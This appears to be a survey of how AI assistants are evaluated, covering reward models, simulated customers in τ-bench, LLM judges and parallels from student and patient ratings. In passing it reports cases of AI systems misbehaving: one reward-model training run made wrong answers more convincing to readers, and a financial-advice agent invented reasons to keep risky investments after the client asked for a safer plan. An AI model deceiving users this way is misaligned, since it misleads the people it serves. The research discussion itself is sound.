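These results suggest the main problem was the reward model rather than the voters. People can see garbled lettering in an image and know whether they asked for a cartoon, so explicit checks helped the model win more of their votes. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training on predicted arena votes made wrong answers more convincing to people.

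But the final test again used Arena votes, so it couldn't reveal faults that voters overlook. A checklist written from the user's request can also miss facts she left out, as in the spare-room example.

Flaws in a reward model could also affect Arena's AutoEval ratings, which cover image generation too. If a developer trains a model against a reward model similar to AutoEval's, the tricks that raised the model's reward in training could also raise its provisional rating. Arena labels these scores and updates them once enough people have voted, which would help if voters notice the tricks.

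Arena's agents, which judge an application by using it, can also supply the reward for training. Arena reported a 50-point gain from a reward model that relied only on this kind of interaction. Using an application can reveal faults that a user voting quickly would miss.

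## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. With one, a company can put the same request to an agent hundreds of times for a few cents each time. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports that development teams commonly choose between versions of an agent this way, with a second language model scoring the conversations.

### How τ-bench works

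In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues test customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. A test has four steps:

1. A language model playing the customer receives an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, she wants to exchange only the thermostat.
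2. The agent receives the shop's policy and tools for looking up and changing orders.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state, and searches the agent's replies for any information the customer was supposed to get. The agent passes only if both are right.

The program does the grading, so an agent can't pass by flattering the customer or falsely telling her that an exchange went through. But the customer's behavior still affects the score. Suppose she asks for both exchanges and mentions her condition about the keyboard only after the agent has ordered a compact one. The database is now wrong, so the agent fails. If she had stated the condition in her first message, the same agent might have passed.

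Yao and colleagues accept that passing may be necessary for good service but not sufficient. The database would look the same if the agent had made the customer repeat herself many times. They also traced 4 of the 40 failures they examined to the instruction given to the simulated customer rather than to the agent.

Newer benchmarks still use a simulated customer. In some tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), much as a caller to technical support might change a setting on her own phone. *T1-Bench* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that span several kinds of service.

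### The same tasks with people

Zhou and colleagues repeated τ-bench with people as the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and gave each of the 165 tasks to three of them. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the automatic check stayed the same. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent passed in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It passed more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and in 77.8 percent of conversations with the most favourable one. A company that relied on that simulator would expect its agent to fail about 22 customers in 100, but the agent failed in about 36 of every 100 conversations with people.

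The simulators were easier customers. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31 models.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression, such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change the request or suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name and postcode, and the order number if the customer had it. A human participant typed only the name and postcode, had to try again when the agent couldn't find the account, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. A human participant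 twice replied that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent for help.

These differences probably made the agent's job easier, but the study didn't vary them one at a time, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. A pass rate close to 63.6 percent also wouldn't prove that a simulator is realistic. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, the agent passed less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because those models had trouble following the customer's instructions.

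Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator out of 100 by averaging six measures of how closely it matched people in its behaviour, its effect on the agent's pass rate and its ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of human participants compared with the others scored 92.7. More capable models didn't reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

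### When the customer and the check disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They said it had in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and said it had not, or had only partly done so, in 33 percent of those that passed. At a pass rate of 63.6 percent, the participants and the check would disagree on roughly 47 of every 100 conversations. Of these, 26 would have failed the check and 21 would have passed it.

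Some participants were probably mistaken. A customer who reads that her new keyboard is on its way may not notice that the agent picked the wrong model. Even careful readers can miss such failures. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench without knowing the results. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5 percent had failed the task, compared with 57.3 percent of all 150, so a good rating gave no indication of whether the agent had succeeded. However, these raters weren't the customers, and they were scoring satisfaction rather than completion.

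The check can also be wrong. It accepts only one final state of the database, so it may reject another solution that the policy allows and the customer would be happy with. Later audits found faulty tasks and scoring in the version of τ-bench that Zhou and colleagues used. If the stored answer to a task is wrong, an agent that does the job properly will fail.

Part of the apparent disagreement may come from the survey. One answer option was that the agent hadn't completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. Refusing is sometimes the correct result, and 81 percent of the conversations given this answer passed the check. If the 33 percent includes some of these conversations, the customer's answer was consistent with the check's result in those cases.

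The participants were also playing a role. None of them owned the keyboard, and someone who forgot the condition about the backlight could have ended the conversation satisfied and left an error in the database. A real customer is less likely to forget what she wants, and she will notice a mistake when the parcel arrives.

Mistakes of this kind would lower the agent's pass rate with people, so role-playing may explain some of the gap between 63.6 and 77.8 percent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such mistakes in 45 failed τ-bench conversations with people and 45 with simulators. It attributed 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulators to the customer alone. But real customers can be vaguer and less patient than paid participants, which would make the agent's job harder. We therefore can't treat 63.6 percent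 as the success rate a shop should expect.

Zhou and colleagues' figures don't show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, someone who knows the policy would have to review a sample of the disputed conversations along with the agent's actions and the customer's instruction.

### Simulators as raters

The program in τ-bench doesn't use the customer's opinion, but other evaluations have the simulator, or another language model, rate the agent as a user would. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.1 answer the participants' survey about the same conversations. Its ratings were higher than the participants' by 1.11 points for how human-like the agent was, on a three-option scale, and by 0.83 points for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-option scale. Both rated the same conversations, so easier customers can't explain the difference.

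GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task, so it was lenient only about the experience of the conversation. Simulated raters aren't always lenient about that either. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a language model repeat the task using each person's background and habits. These "digital twins" tended to report lower satisfaction than the people they imitated. They usually made the same decision about whether to buy something, but only about 2 percent chose the same product.

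A simulator that both holds the conversation and rates it can carry a mistake from the conversation into the rating. If it forgets that the customer wanted clicky switches, it won't ask for them and won't deduct anything when the agent leaves them out. A program that compares the final state with the correct one would catch the omission.

### Different simulators, different speakers

A benchmark usually has one model play every customer. Seshadri and colleagues showed that the choice of model matters by running τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models as the customer. The same agent passed 67.0 percent of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger difference than the one between many competing agents. The newer model may have played the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks during training.

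They then compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels came from five test runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, so the agent had passed the hardest tasks in none of the runs and the easiest in all five. They measured how far the simulations were from the results with people as

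average gap = Σ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulator|

where wᵢ is the share of conversations at difficulty level i. For participants in the United States, the average gap was 15.1 points. Taking absolute values prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. On the hardest tasks, for example, the agent never passed with the simulator but passed 30.8 percent of the time with people. On moderately easy ones, it passed 60 percent of the time with the simulator and 39.0 percent with people. If these two levels have equal weight, the average success rates are 30 and 35 percent, which look similar, but the average gap is 26 points.

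The result for the hardest tasks may be partly due to chance. If the agent passes a task 30 percent of the time, it will fail all five test runs about 17 percent of the time, and the researchers would then have classed the task as one of the hardest. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, because the agent passed more than 60 percent of the shopping tasks overall with simulated customers.

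The simulator also represented some people better than others.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

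The difference between the two groups of American speakers remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 percent, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were small enough that they could be due to chance.

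On the same 18 tasks, the agent passed 50 percent of the time with simulated customers. That is close to its pass rate with real speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points higher than its rate with the other American group. A shop that tested its agent only in simulation would not see that it was serving one group worse.

### Trying to build a better simulator

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. When Seshadri and colleagues instructed it to be less polite, the gap between its results and those of real users shrank by 4.9 points for African American Vernacular English speakers but grew by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving it a typical name and city from each country reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6. Some of these changes may be noise, since they come from five runs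 of 18 tasks.

Zhou and colleagues tried a longer prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The model used polite expressions less often, as people do, but became too uncertain, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Detailed information about individual users has worked better. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for mathematics tutoring or for writing documents. They then had GPT-4o play the users. With a basic prompt, it wrote nearly 90 words per message to the tutor, while people wrote about 16. When it was also given a profile of each user, with details such as message length and feedback style, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.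 A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

But Dou and colleagues took each user's profile from the conversation that user had already had, and a company testing a new product might not have such conversations. The correlations also apply to average ratings for groups of conversations, and individual users varied widely. When two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 85 percent of the time. In about a third of these pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

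Another approach is to train a model to act as a user. Companies train assistants to be clear, thorough and cooperative, which makes them unlike most users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban et al., 2025) trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side, including when to stop.

They also tested whether simulators stayed in their role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. UserLM-8b stayed in its role 94 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 80 percent, but GPT-4o only 39 percent. In the other cases, GPT-4o reverted to acting as an assistant and tried to answer its own question. GPT-4o is a stronger assistant than GPT-4o-mini but did worse as a user on this test, and Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern among Gemini models.

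As the assistant in a set of mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks, so we can't check. UserLM-8b also left out more of the information in the tasks and often added requirements of its own, which could make a task harder than a real user would. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with people, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and GPT-4o 71.2. UserLM-8b sometimes began the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

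Trained simulators have improved since then. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 71.8 percent of conversations with its model, UserLM-2.0, passed a test of naturalness, compared with 14.1 percent for the best previously released simulator and 100 percent for real conversations. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains simulators to write messages that a judge can't tell from a real user's, and tests them on 360 people. However, a simulated customer could sound exactly like a person and still mention the backlight sooner than a person would.

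### Related models as agent, customer and judge

In a fully automated evaluation, models from one company may play the agent, the customer and the judge. The main danger is that the judge will favor the style of models from its own family. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four language models judge how agents handled simulated complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family. Bodhwani and colleagues estimated this advantage at 0.75 points on a 7-point scale, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. If two agents deserve 5.0 and 4.5, and the judge is from the same family as the second, the second would win with 5.25.

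*Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT and Claude models but not in the Llama and Mistral families. Dou and colleagues tested five models as raters and found no sign that any of them favoured its own work. The bias may depend on the model and on what it is judging, so evaluators would have to test for it each time, for example by adding a judge from another company.

Using the same model family for the agent and the simulated customer seems to matter less, at least for broad rankings. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 versions of agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from τ²-bench's own check. When they replaced the customer with GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.93.

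The judge was much less reliable when agents were closely matched. It picked the worse agent in 31 percent of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, compared with less than 1 percent of pairs that were further apart. Companies usually have to choose between closely matched agents, such as last month's version and this month's.

A judge's approval was a much better sign of success when the judge could see more than the messages. Overall, 40 percent of the conversations failed the task. The failure rate was 20 percent among conversations accepted by a judge that saw the customer's goal and the agent's use of tools, and 33 percent among those accepted by a judge that saw only the messages and rated them as a shopper would.

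A biased simulated user may be harder to detect than a biased judge. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulator so that it gave one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing sets of tests for simulators did not detect the bias. Checking whether messages sound human might not expose it either, because a kind message to one agent and a cool one to another can both sound natural.

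### What simulation is good for

Simulators can repeat a conversation in a way that people can't, because a person who had already made the same request several times would no longer behave like a new customer. Yao and colleagues used this to measure reliability, the chance that an agent passes the same task on every one of several attempts. An agent with a 90 percent chance of passing each time has only a 43 percent chance of passing eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

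Simulated customers are also useful for finding faults. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) searches for simulated customers who are difficult but still want what the task says they want. If an agent cancels the wrong order when such a customer changes the subject, the developer has found a real fault, even if few real customers behave that way. The simulation doesn't show how often the fault will occur in practice. Naous and colleagues also recommend simulators for finding flaws that affect many users, but say researchers still need to work with real experts in fields such as law and science.

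Evaluators can also use simulators to compare many agents cheaply, if they check the result with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. They also recommend testing a simulator on different human conversations from the ones used to improve it. Otherwise it could match only the people it was adjusted to imitate.

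The check with people should cover at least two agents. If a simulator adds 14 points to every agent's pass rate, the ranking is still correct. But suppose agent A asks good questions and agent B tends to guess. With a simulator that volunteers everything, A might pass 75 percent of tasks and B 78 percent. With people, who leave things out, A might pass 70 percent and B 60 percent. Zhou and colleagues' participants used only one agent, so the study shows that most simulators raised that agent's pass rate, but it can't show whether they would have ranked the wrong agent first.

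Such a check is affordable. An evaluator needs about 170 human conversations with each agent to distinguish a difference between pass rates of 60 and 70 percent from chance. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, this would cost around $1,000 per agent. Checking whether the ranking holds for each group of customers would cost more, because every group would need a sample of about that size.

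## When is the person being helped the right judge?

Checking simulated users against real ones makes sense only if a real user's reaction is worth knowing. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a speech for his sister's wedding. He knows which stories would embarrass her, how long he can talk before he gets too nervous to continue, and whether he wants the guests to laugh or cry. A professional speechwriter scoring the draft would know none of this. The man also has to deliver the speech, so the result affects him directly.

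The man giving the speech also has a claim to choose the draft, whether or not he judges well. Even if the speechwriter could better predict which draft the guests would enjoy, it would still be his speech. If he wants a plain one, an evaluator who scores an elaborate one higher is crediting the assistant for something he didn't ask for. A patient has the same claim when she turns down a treatment because she would rather spend the time at home.

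Researchers can test whether users know things that outsiders miss. They can't test the claim that users have a right to decide in the same way, because that claim would still stand even if outsiders turned out to predict better.

### What outsiders miss

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) describes a study run in 2021 and 2022, in which 51 students and staff at a university brought their own questions to a text chat. Another 25 people played the assistant and searched the web for answers. The users rated each conversation from 0 to 4. Groups of three outsiders then read conversations and tried to rate them as the user would.

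The outsiders' median rating matched the user's exactly in 33 percent of conversations. Much of the disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and when the researchers merged those two grades, the match rose to 62 percent. The outsiders did better at comparisons. When a user had rated two conversations differently, the outsiders ranked them in the same order as the user 71 to 77 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the outsiders' ratings.

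After the outsiders discussed the conversations they had scored differently, they agreed with each other almost completely, but their ratings were hardly any closer to the user's. They matched the user's exact rating in only 35 percent of conversations. Their agreement was therefore not a sign that the labels were right, though evaluators often treat it as one. Majority voting also lost information. When the outsiders split two to one on whether the user was satisfied, the user agreed with the lone dissenter 36 percent of the time.

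In 29 of the 33 conversations where the user's and outsiders' ratings differed by at least two grades, the user gave the lower rating. Users complained most often that replies were too short to be useful. They also complained that replies were too long, too slow to arrive or, in one case, aggressive in tone. Someone who reads a finished transcript doesn't have to wait for the replies and may not mind skimming a long one. The assistants in this study were people with no training in winning approval, so we can infer little from this result about how users and outsiders would differ over a flattering model.

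Experts and users also disagreed in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), which compared 403 pairs of dialogues. The experts' choice conflicted with the users' ratings in about a third of the pairs. The rate was 45 percent when the users' ratings of the two dialogues were one point apart and 16 percent when they were four points apart. Some of the disagreement may arise because users apply the scale differently, with one giving a 4 where another would give a 5.

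Emotional conversations are a harder test. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with unnamed models on subjects such as money, friends and politics, and then chose among different versions of each reply. In a pilot with seven of the conversations, three outsiders tried to predict these choices. The least accurate was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and the most accurate 72 percent. The researchers also gave 11 language models each participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation, but most models' overall scores didn't improve.

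Personal requests may be especially hard for outsiders to judge. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of human judges agreed on 94 percent of ordinary prompts but only 40 percent of prompts adapted to a particular user. The second figure is at most weak evidence, because it comes from very few cases and has a margin of error of 43 points.

### How steady a preference is

The preferences that the outsiders were trying to match were not stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. This rose to 74 percent when they had first called one response much better, and fell to 59 percent when they had first called it slightly better.

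Suppose everyone has a lasting preference and reports it correctly with probability p on each occasion. Leaving ties aside, the two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.8, so an outsider who knew everyone's lasting preference would match any single vote only 80 percent of the time. If the people in AttuneBench were about as changeable, the best outsider's 72 percent was only about 8 points below the limit.

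A fifth of the votes are noise, which is a good reason to collect several from each person. But that noise doesn't justify giving the decision to someone else, because people whose preferences vary are still entitled to choose for themselves.

### Whose preferences

If users wanted much the same things, a panel of careful outsiders could learn what those were and judge on everyone's behalf. The best evidence that users' wants differ more than this comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Participants opened each conversation on a subject of their choice, rated replies from up to four models, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers asked for some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects and some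 about anything at all.

The models' ranking varied with where participants lived and what they talked about. Compared with the overall order, Google's palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. The model zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the order of the top ten models also varied between random samples of 100 people.

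Differences in what people asked don't explain all the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from very different people, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, but the participants' preferences still differed.

In the American sample, even the most popular model came first only 45 percent of the time when participants saw it beside three others. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more often than not. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the average American did slightly better than with a representative 100, but people who weren't white did worse, which the average alone would not show.

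Participants agreed much more about the importance of facts than about the importance of values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average. They rated the importance of an assistant reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with answers spread across the scale. An outside grader who checks facts therefore serves nearly all users, while one who scores an answer about abortion for "balance" favors some users' values over others'.

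Kirk and colleagues don't treat preferences as decisive, because a person may want something that harms her if she lacks information, or something that comes at other people's expense. The study used older models limited to about 50 words per reply, so its specific rankings are out of date.

### Help beyond the finished output

Some of what the user knows emerges only during the work. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Completion ≠ Collaboration*) argues that tests of agents wrongly treat the first request as a full statement of what the user needs. People revise their goals as they learn more, and the request may be narrower than what they want. A tourist who asks for a week's itinerary in Rome also wants to know what is worth seeing and why.

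In one of their cases, a client with a new house and a first child asks an agent for financial advice. The agent produces a complete plan from her answers about income and risk. She then talks to colleagues, realises she misjudged how much risk her household can take, and asks for a safer plan. The agent contradicts itself and invents reasons for keeping the risky investments. A judge who compared the first plan with her first request could have given the plan full marks.

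Shen and colleagues propose measuring what the user's effort adds. One of their measures is

refinement gain = average of (best score − score of the first draft)

In a travel-planning test, GPT-4o played the user, and a language model checked each plan against common sense and the user's constraints. Claude Sonnet 4's plans improved from 0.643 to 0.680 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly within the first five rounds. As the assistant, GPT-4o did worse with the simulated user's help than alone, finishing at 0.479 against 0.518, partly because it got stuck repeating the same actions.

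The experiment had no real users, so it doesn't test the claim that people's goals change. Nor do all of the paper's other cases favour the user as judge. In one, a student gets step-by-step homework answers and then does badly on the next test, much as in the Turkish school trial. Unlike the client, who knew something the evaluator didn't, the student was missing something a teacher could have told her. Universities have been collecting students' opinions of their teachers for about a century, so they have far more evidence on the student's problem than AI companies do.

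### Students as judges of teaching

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. All sections of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams. The professors shared the marking, each marking the same question for every student, so none could earn good ratings by marking generously. Students then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses, regardless of their calculus grades.

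Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in the later courses. They ranked the professors on both measures and on students' ratings of how effective each professor was in "facilitating my learning". A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
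| Student ratings and calculus results | 0.36 |
| Student ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Calculus results and results in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor who ranked last for students' later results ranked sixth in student ratings. Students whose professors had more experience and higher academic rank tended to do worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may have taught more closely to the exam, which all the professors saw in advance, but they couldn't test this.

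The last correlation probably overstates the conflict. Carrell and West's main statistical model implies a figure nearer −0.15 for the same two measures, which could be due to chance. The effects were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The evidence on ratings is firmer. Higher ratings on each of the six questions that Carrell and West report were associated with worse later results, though three of these associations were only marginally significant.

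The academy would not have done better by trusting its calculus exam instead. The exam was a measured outcome, but it was no better a guide to later performance than the ratings were. The students had judged roughly what the exam measured, and neither the ratings nor the exam captured what showed up a year or more later.

Even the link between ratings and exam results may not hold elsewhere. For decades, universities relied on a 1981 review by Peter Cohen, which found a correlation of 0.43 between students' ratings of their teachers and how much the students learned. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, traced this correlation to small studies. With only five classes, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Two studies from 1953 with five classes each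 found correlations of about 0.9 and −0.8. When Uttl and colleagues adjusted Cohen's data for this bias, the correlation fell to 0.27, and in their updated collection of studies it was no longer significant.

Defenders of student ratings say that students are uniquely placed to judge because they attend the whole course. This is true for some questions, such as whether they could follow the explanations. Uttl and colleagues note that giving professors their ratings as feedback is not very controversial. The dispute is about using ratings to decide who gets promoted.

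*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports a Harvard physics experiment that shows more directly how students can misjudge their own learning. The experiment randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or to a class in which they worked on problems in small groups. Both classes covered the same material, and the groups swapped methods for a second topic. After the problem-solving class, students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test but felt that they had learned less.

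The likely reason is that students mistook the ease of following a smooth lecture for learning, and took the confusion of working on a problem as a sign that the class was failing. They were presumably right that the problem-solving class was harder work, but they misjudged how much they learned from it, which they had no way to observe until they took the test.

### Patients as judges of care

Medicine has a well-known warning about patient satisfaction, although it is weaker than it sounds. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed nearly 52,000 American adults who had rated their satisfaction with their doctors. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital admission, 8.8 percent higher health spending and a 26 percent higher risk of dying over the following years. They were less likely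 to visit an emergency department.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm. But the study was observational, so serious illness could also explain the result. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often, may get more attention and may be more grateful for it. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic conditions and self-rated health, but a survey can't capture everything about how ill someone is.

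A small gap in that adjustment would be enough to explain the higher death rate among satisfied patients. Suppose the survey misses a serious illness in 10 percent of satisfied patients and 5 percent of dissatisfied ones. If 20 percent of people with the illness die, and 2 percent of everyone else, the death rates are 3.8 percent for the satisfied group and 2.9 percent for the dissatisfied one. Satisfied patients would be 31 percent more likely to die, even though satisfaction had no effect on deaths. The study also didn't establish that the extra care was unnecessary. The results are a good reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of safety, but they don't show that pleasing patients raises their risk of death.

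Doctors still rely on patients' word for other things, most clearly pain. Trials of painkillers usually ask patients to rate their pain, often from 0 to 10, and treat the answer as the main result. The patient's rating is the right measure because pain is an experience. A healthy-looking scan doesn't prove a patient wrong when she says her back hurts, and a drug that improved a patient's scan but left her in the same pain would have failed to do what she took it for.

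A patient isn't the right judge of why her pain changed. Suppose average pain ratings fall from 7 to 4 among patients on a new drug, and from 7 to 5 among patients on a dummy pill. A patient who took the drug can truthfully say that her pain fell by 3 points, but she can't tell that only about 1 of them came from the drug. Researchers find this out by comparing the groups without telling patients which pill they took. She also can't feel whether the drug is slowly damaging her liver.

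### A test by kind of claim

In each of these fields, the same person is a reliable judge of some things but not others, depending on what it would take to show that she is wrong. Only her own later choices could count against her claim that she prefers one draft, but we can check whether she can deduct her spare room by reading the tax code, without relying on her judgment.

| What the user says | Example | How far her word settles it |
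|---|---|---|
| Preference | "I like this draft better" | Almost entirely, though she may answer differently next week |
| Experience | "It hurts less" or "I couldn't follow that" | Almost entirely for how it felt, but not for what caused it |
| Fit to purpose | "This plan is what I need" | She decides the purpose, but not whether the plan will achieve it |
| A fact she can check | "The meeting is now on Thursday" | Largely, if she looked |
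| A fact she can't check | "I can deduct this room" | Very little |

Fit to purpose is the difficult row because it combines a goal with a prediction. Shen and colleagues' client is the authority on how much risk her family is willing to live with, but not on how much risk a particular fund carries. An adviser can't overrule her if she calls the plan unsuitable because she no longer wants to gamble, but he should if she calls it suitable because she thinks the fund can't lose money.

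The table also helps with the disputed conversations in the customer-service test. A customer's statement that she is happy with the compact keyboard should count, but the database is a more reliable source on whether the shop has sent the full-size one.

Even on factual matters, the evaluator often needs information from the user. Nobody could have judged the spare-room advice properly without knowing how the woman was employed.

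A user's preferences are also decisive only in her own affairs. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend can say which reply she found more comforting, but she can't settle whether she treated the friend fairly, since the friend has a view of that too. Schools have a similar reason not to leave the assessment of a course entirely to its students, because later teachers and employers depend on what those students know.

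A user may be able to judge how much an error matters even if she couldn't have found it herself. For example, a traveller might not care that an itinerary misdates a church but care a great deal that it gives the wrong closing time. A factuality audit like Arena's can identify both errors, and she can then say which one would affect her trip.

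## Which designs separate the person helped from the judge?

A user can say what she wanted and how the help felt, but someone else often has to check whether it worked. Evaluators can divide these jobs in several ways, most of which keep the user involved and add evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion.

| Design | Who supplies the facts and sets the task | Who gets the help | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
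| Random assignment with a measured outcome | Usually the researchers | Participant | Answer key, test or clock |
| Blind expert grading | A professional who has done the work | Nobody | Other professionals |
| Sandwiching | Researchers | A non-expert | Experts or an answer key |
| Paired ratings | Researchers | Participant | Participant and outsiders, separately |
| Rating after the outcome | Researchers | Participant | The same participant, better informed |
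| Planted errors | Researchers | Participant | Participant, whom the researchers check against the known error |
| Assigned adviser | Researchers | Participant | Participant, whom the researchers check against a key |

### Scoring the result

Evaluators can avoid relying on opinions by randomly giving people different assistants, or none, and scoring what they achieve, as METR did with programmers' working times. If everyone's tasks are fixed in advance, users can't drift towards the ones the assistant does well. A flattering or confident answer raises the score only if it leads to a better result. Participants can still rate the help, so researchers can see how closely the ratings match the results.

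Lee and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence on four early language models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jumbo. In one task, 342 people took a ten-question quiz and could consult a model on half the questions. In another, 350 people worked on a crossword for about half an hour with a model's help.

| Model | Quiz answers correct | Helpfulness in quiz (1 to 5) | Crossword letters correct | Helpfulness in crossword (1 to 5) |
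|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 4.60 | 63% | 3.14 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 3.84 | 47% | 2.27 |
| Davinci | 48% | 3.52 | 55% | 1.92 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 3.26 | 56% | 2.20 |

In both tasks, users gave the highest rating to the most useful model. Their ratings were less reliable for the other three. TextBabbage's users got the fewest crossword letters right but gave it the second-highest rating, although the differences among these three models were small enough to be due to chance. They also found its writing much more fluent than Davinci's or Jumbo's. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook confident, fluent misinformation for help. For example, when one user asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered "The United States".

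Results for individual puzzles were less favorable to TextDavinci. Its users rated it the most helpful model on all five, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one. On another, they did worse than users of other models.

Testing the models without users would have given different results. TextBabbage was the least accurate model on nutrition questions when it answered alone, but people who consulted it tied for the best score. Lee and colleagues think people may have used it to look up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer.

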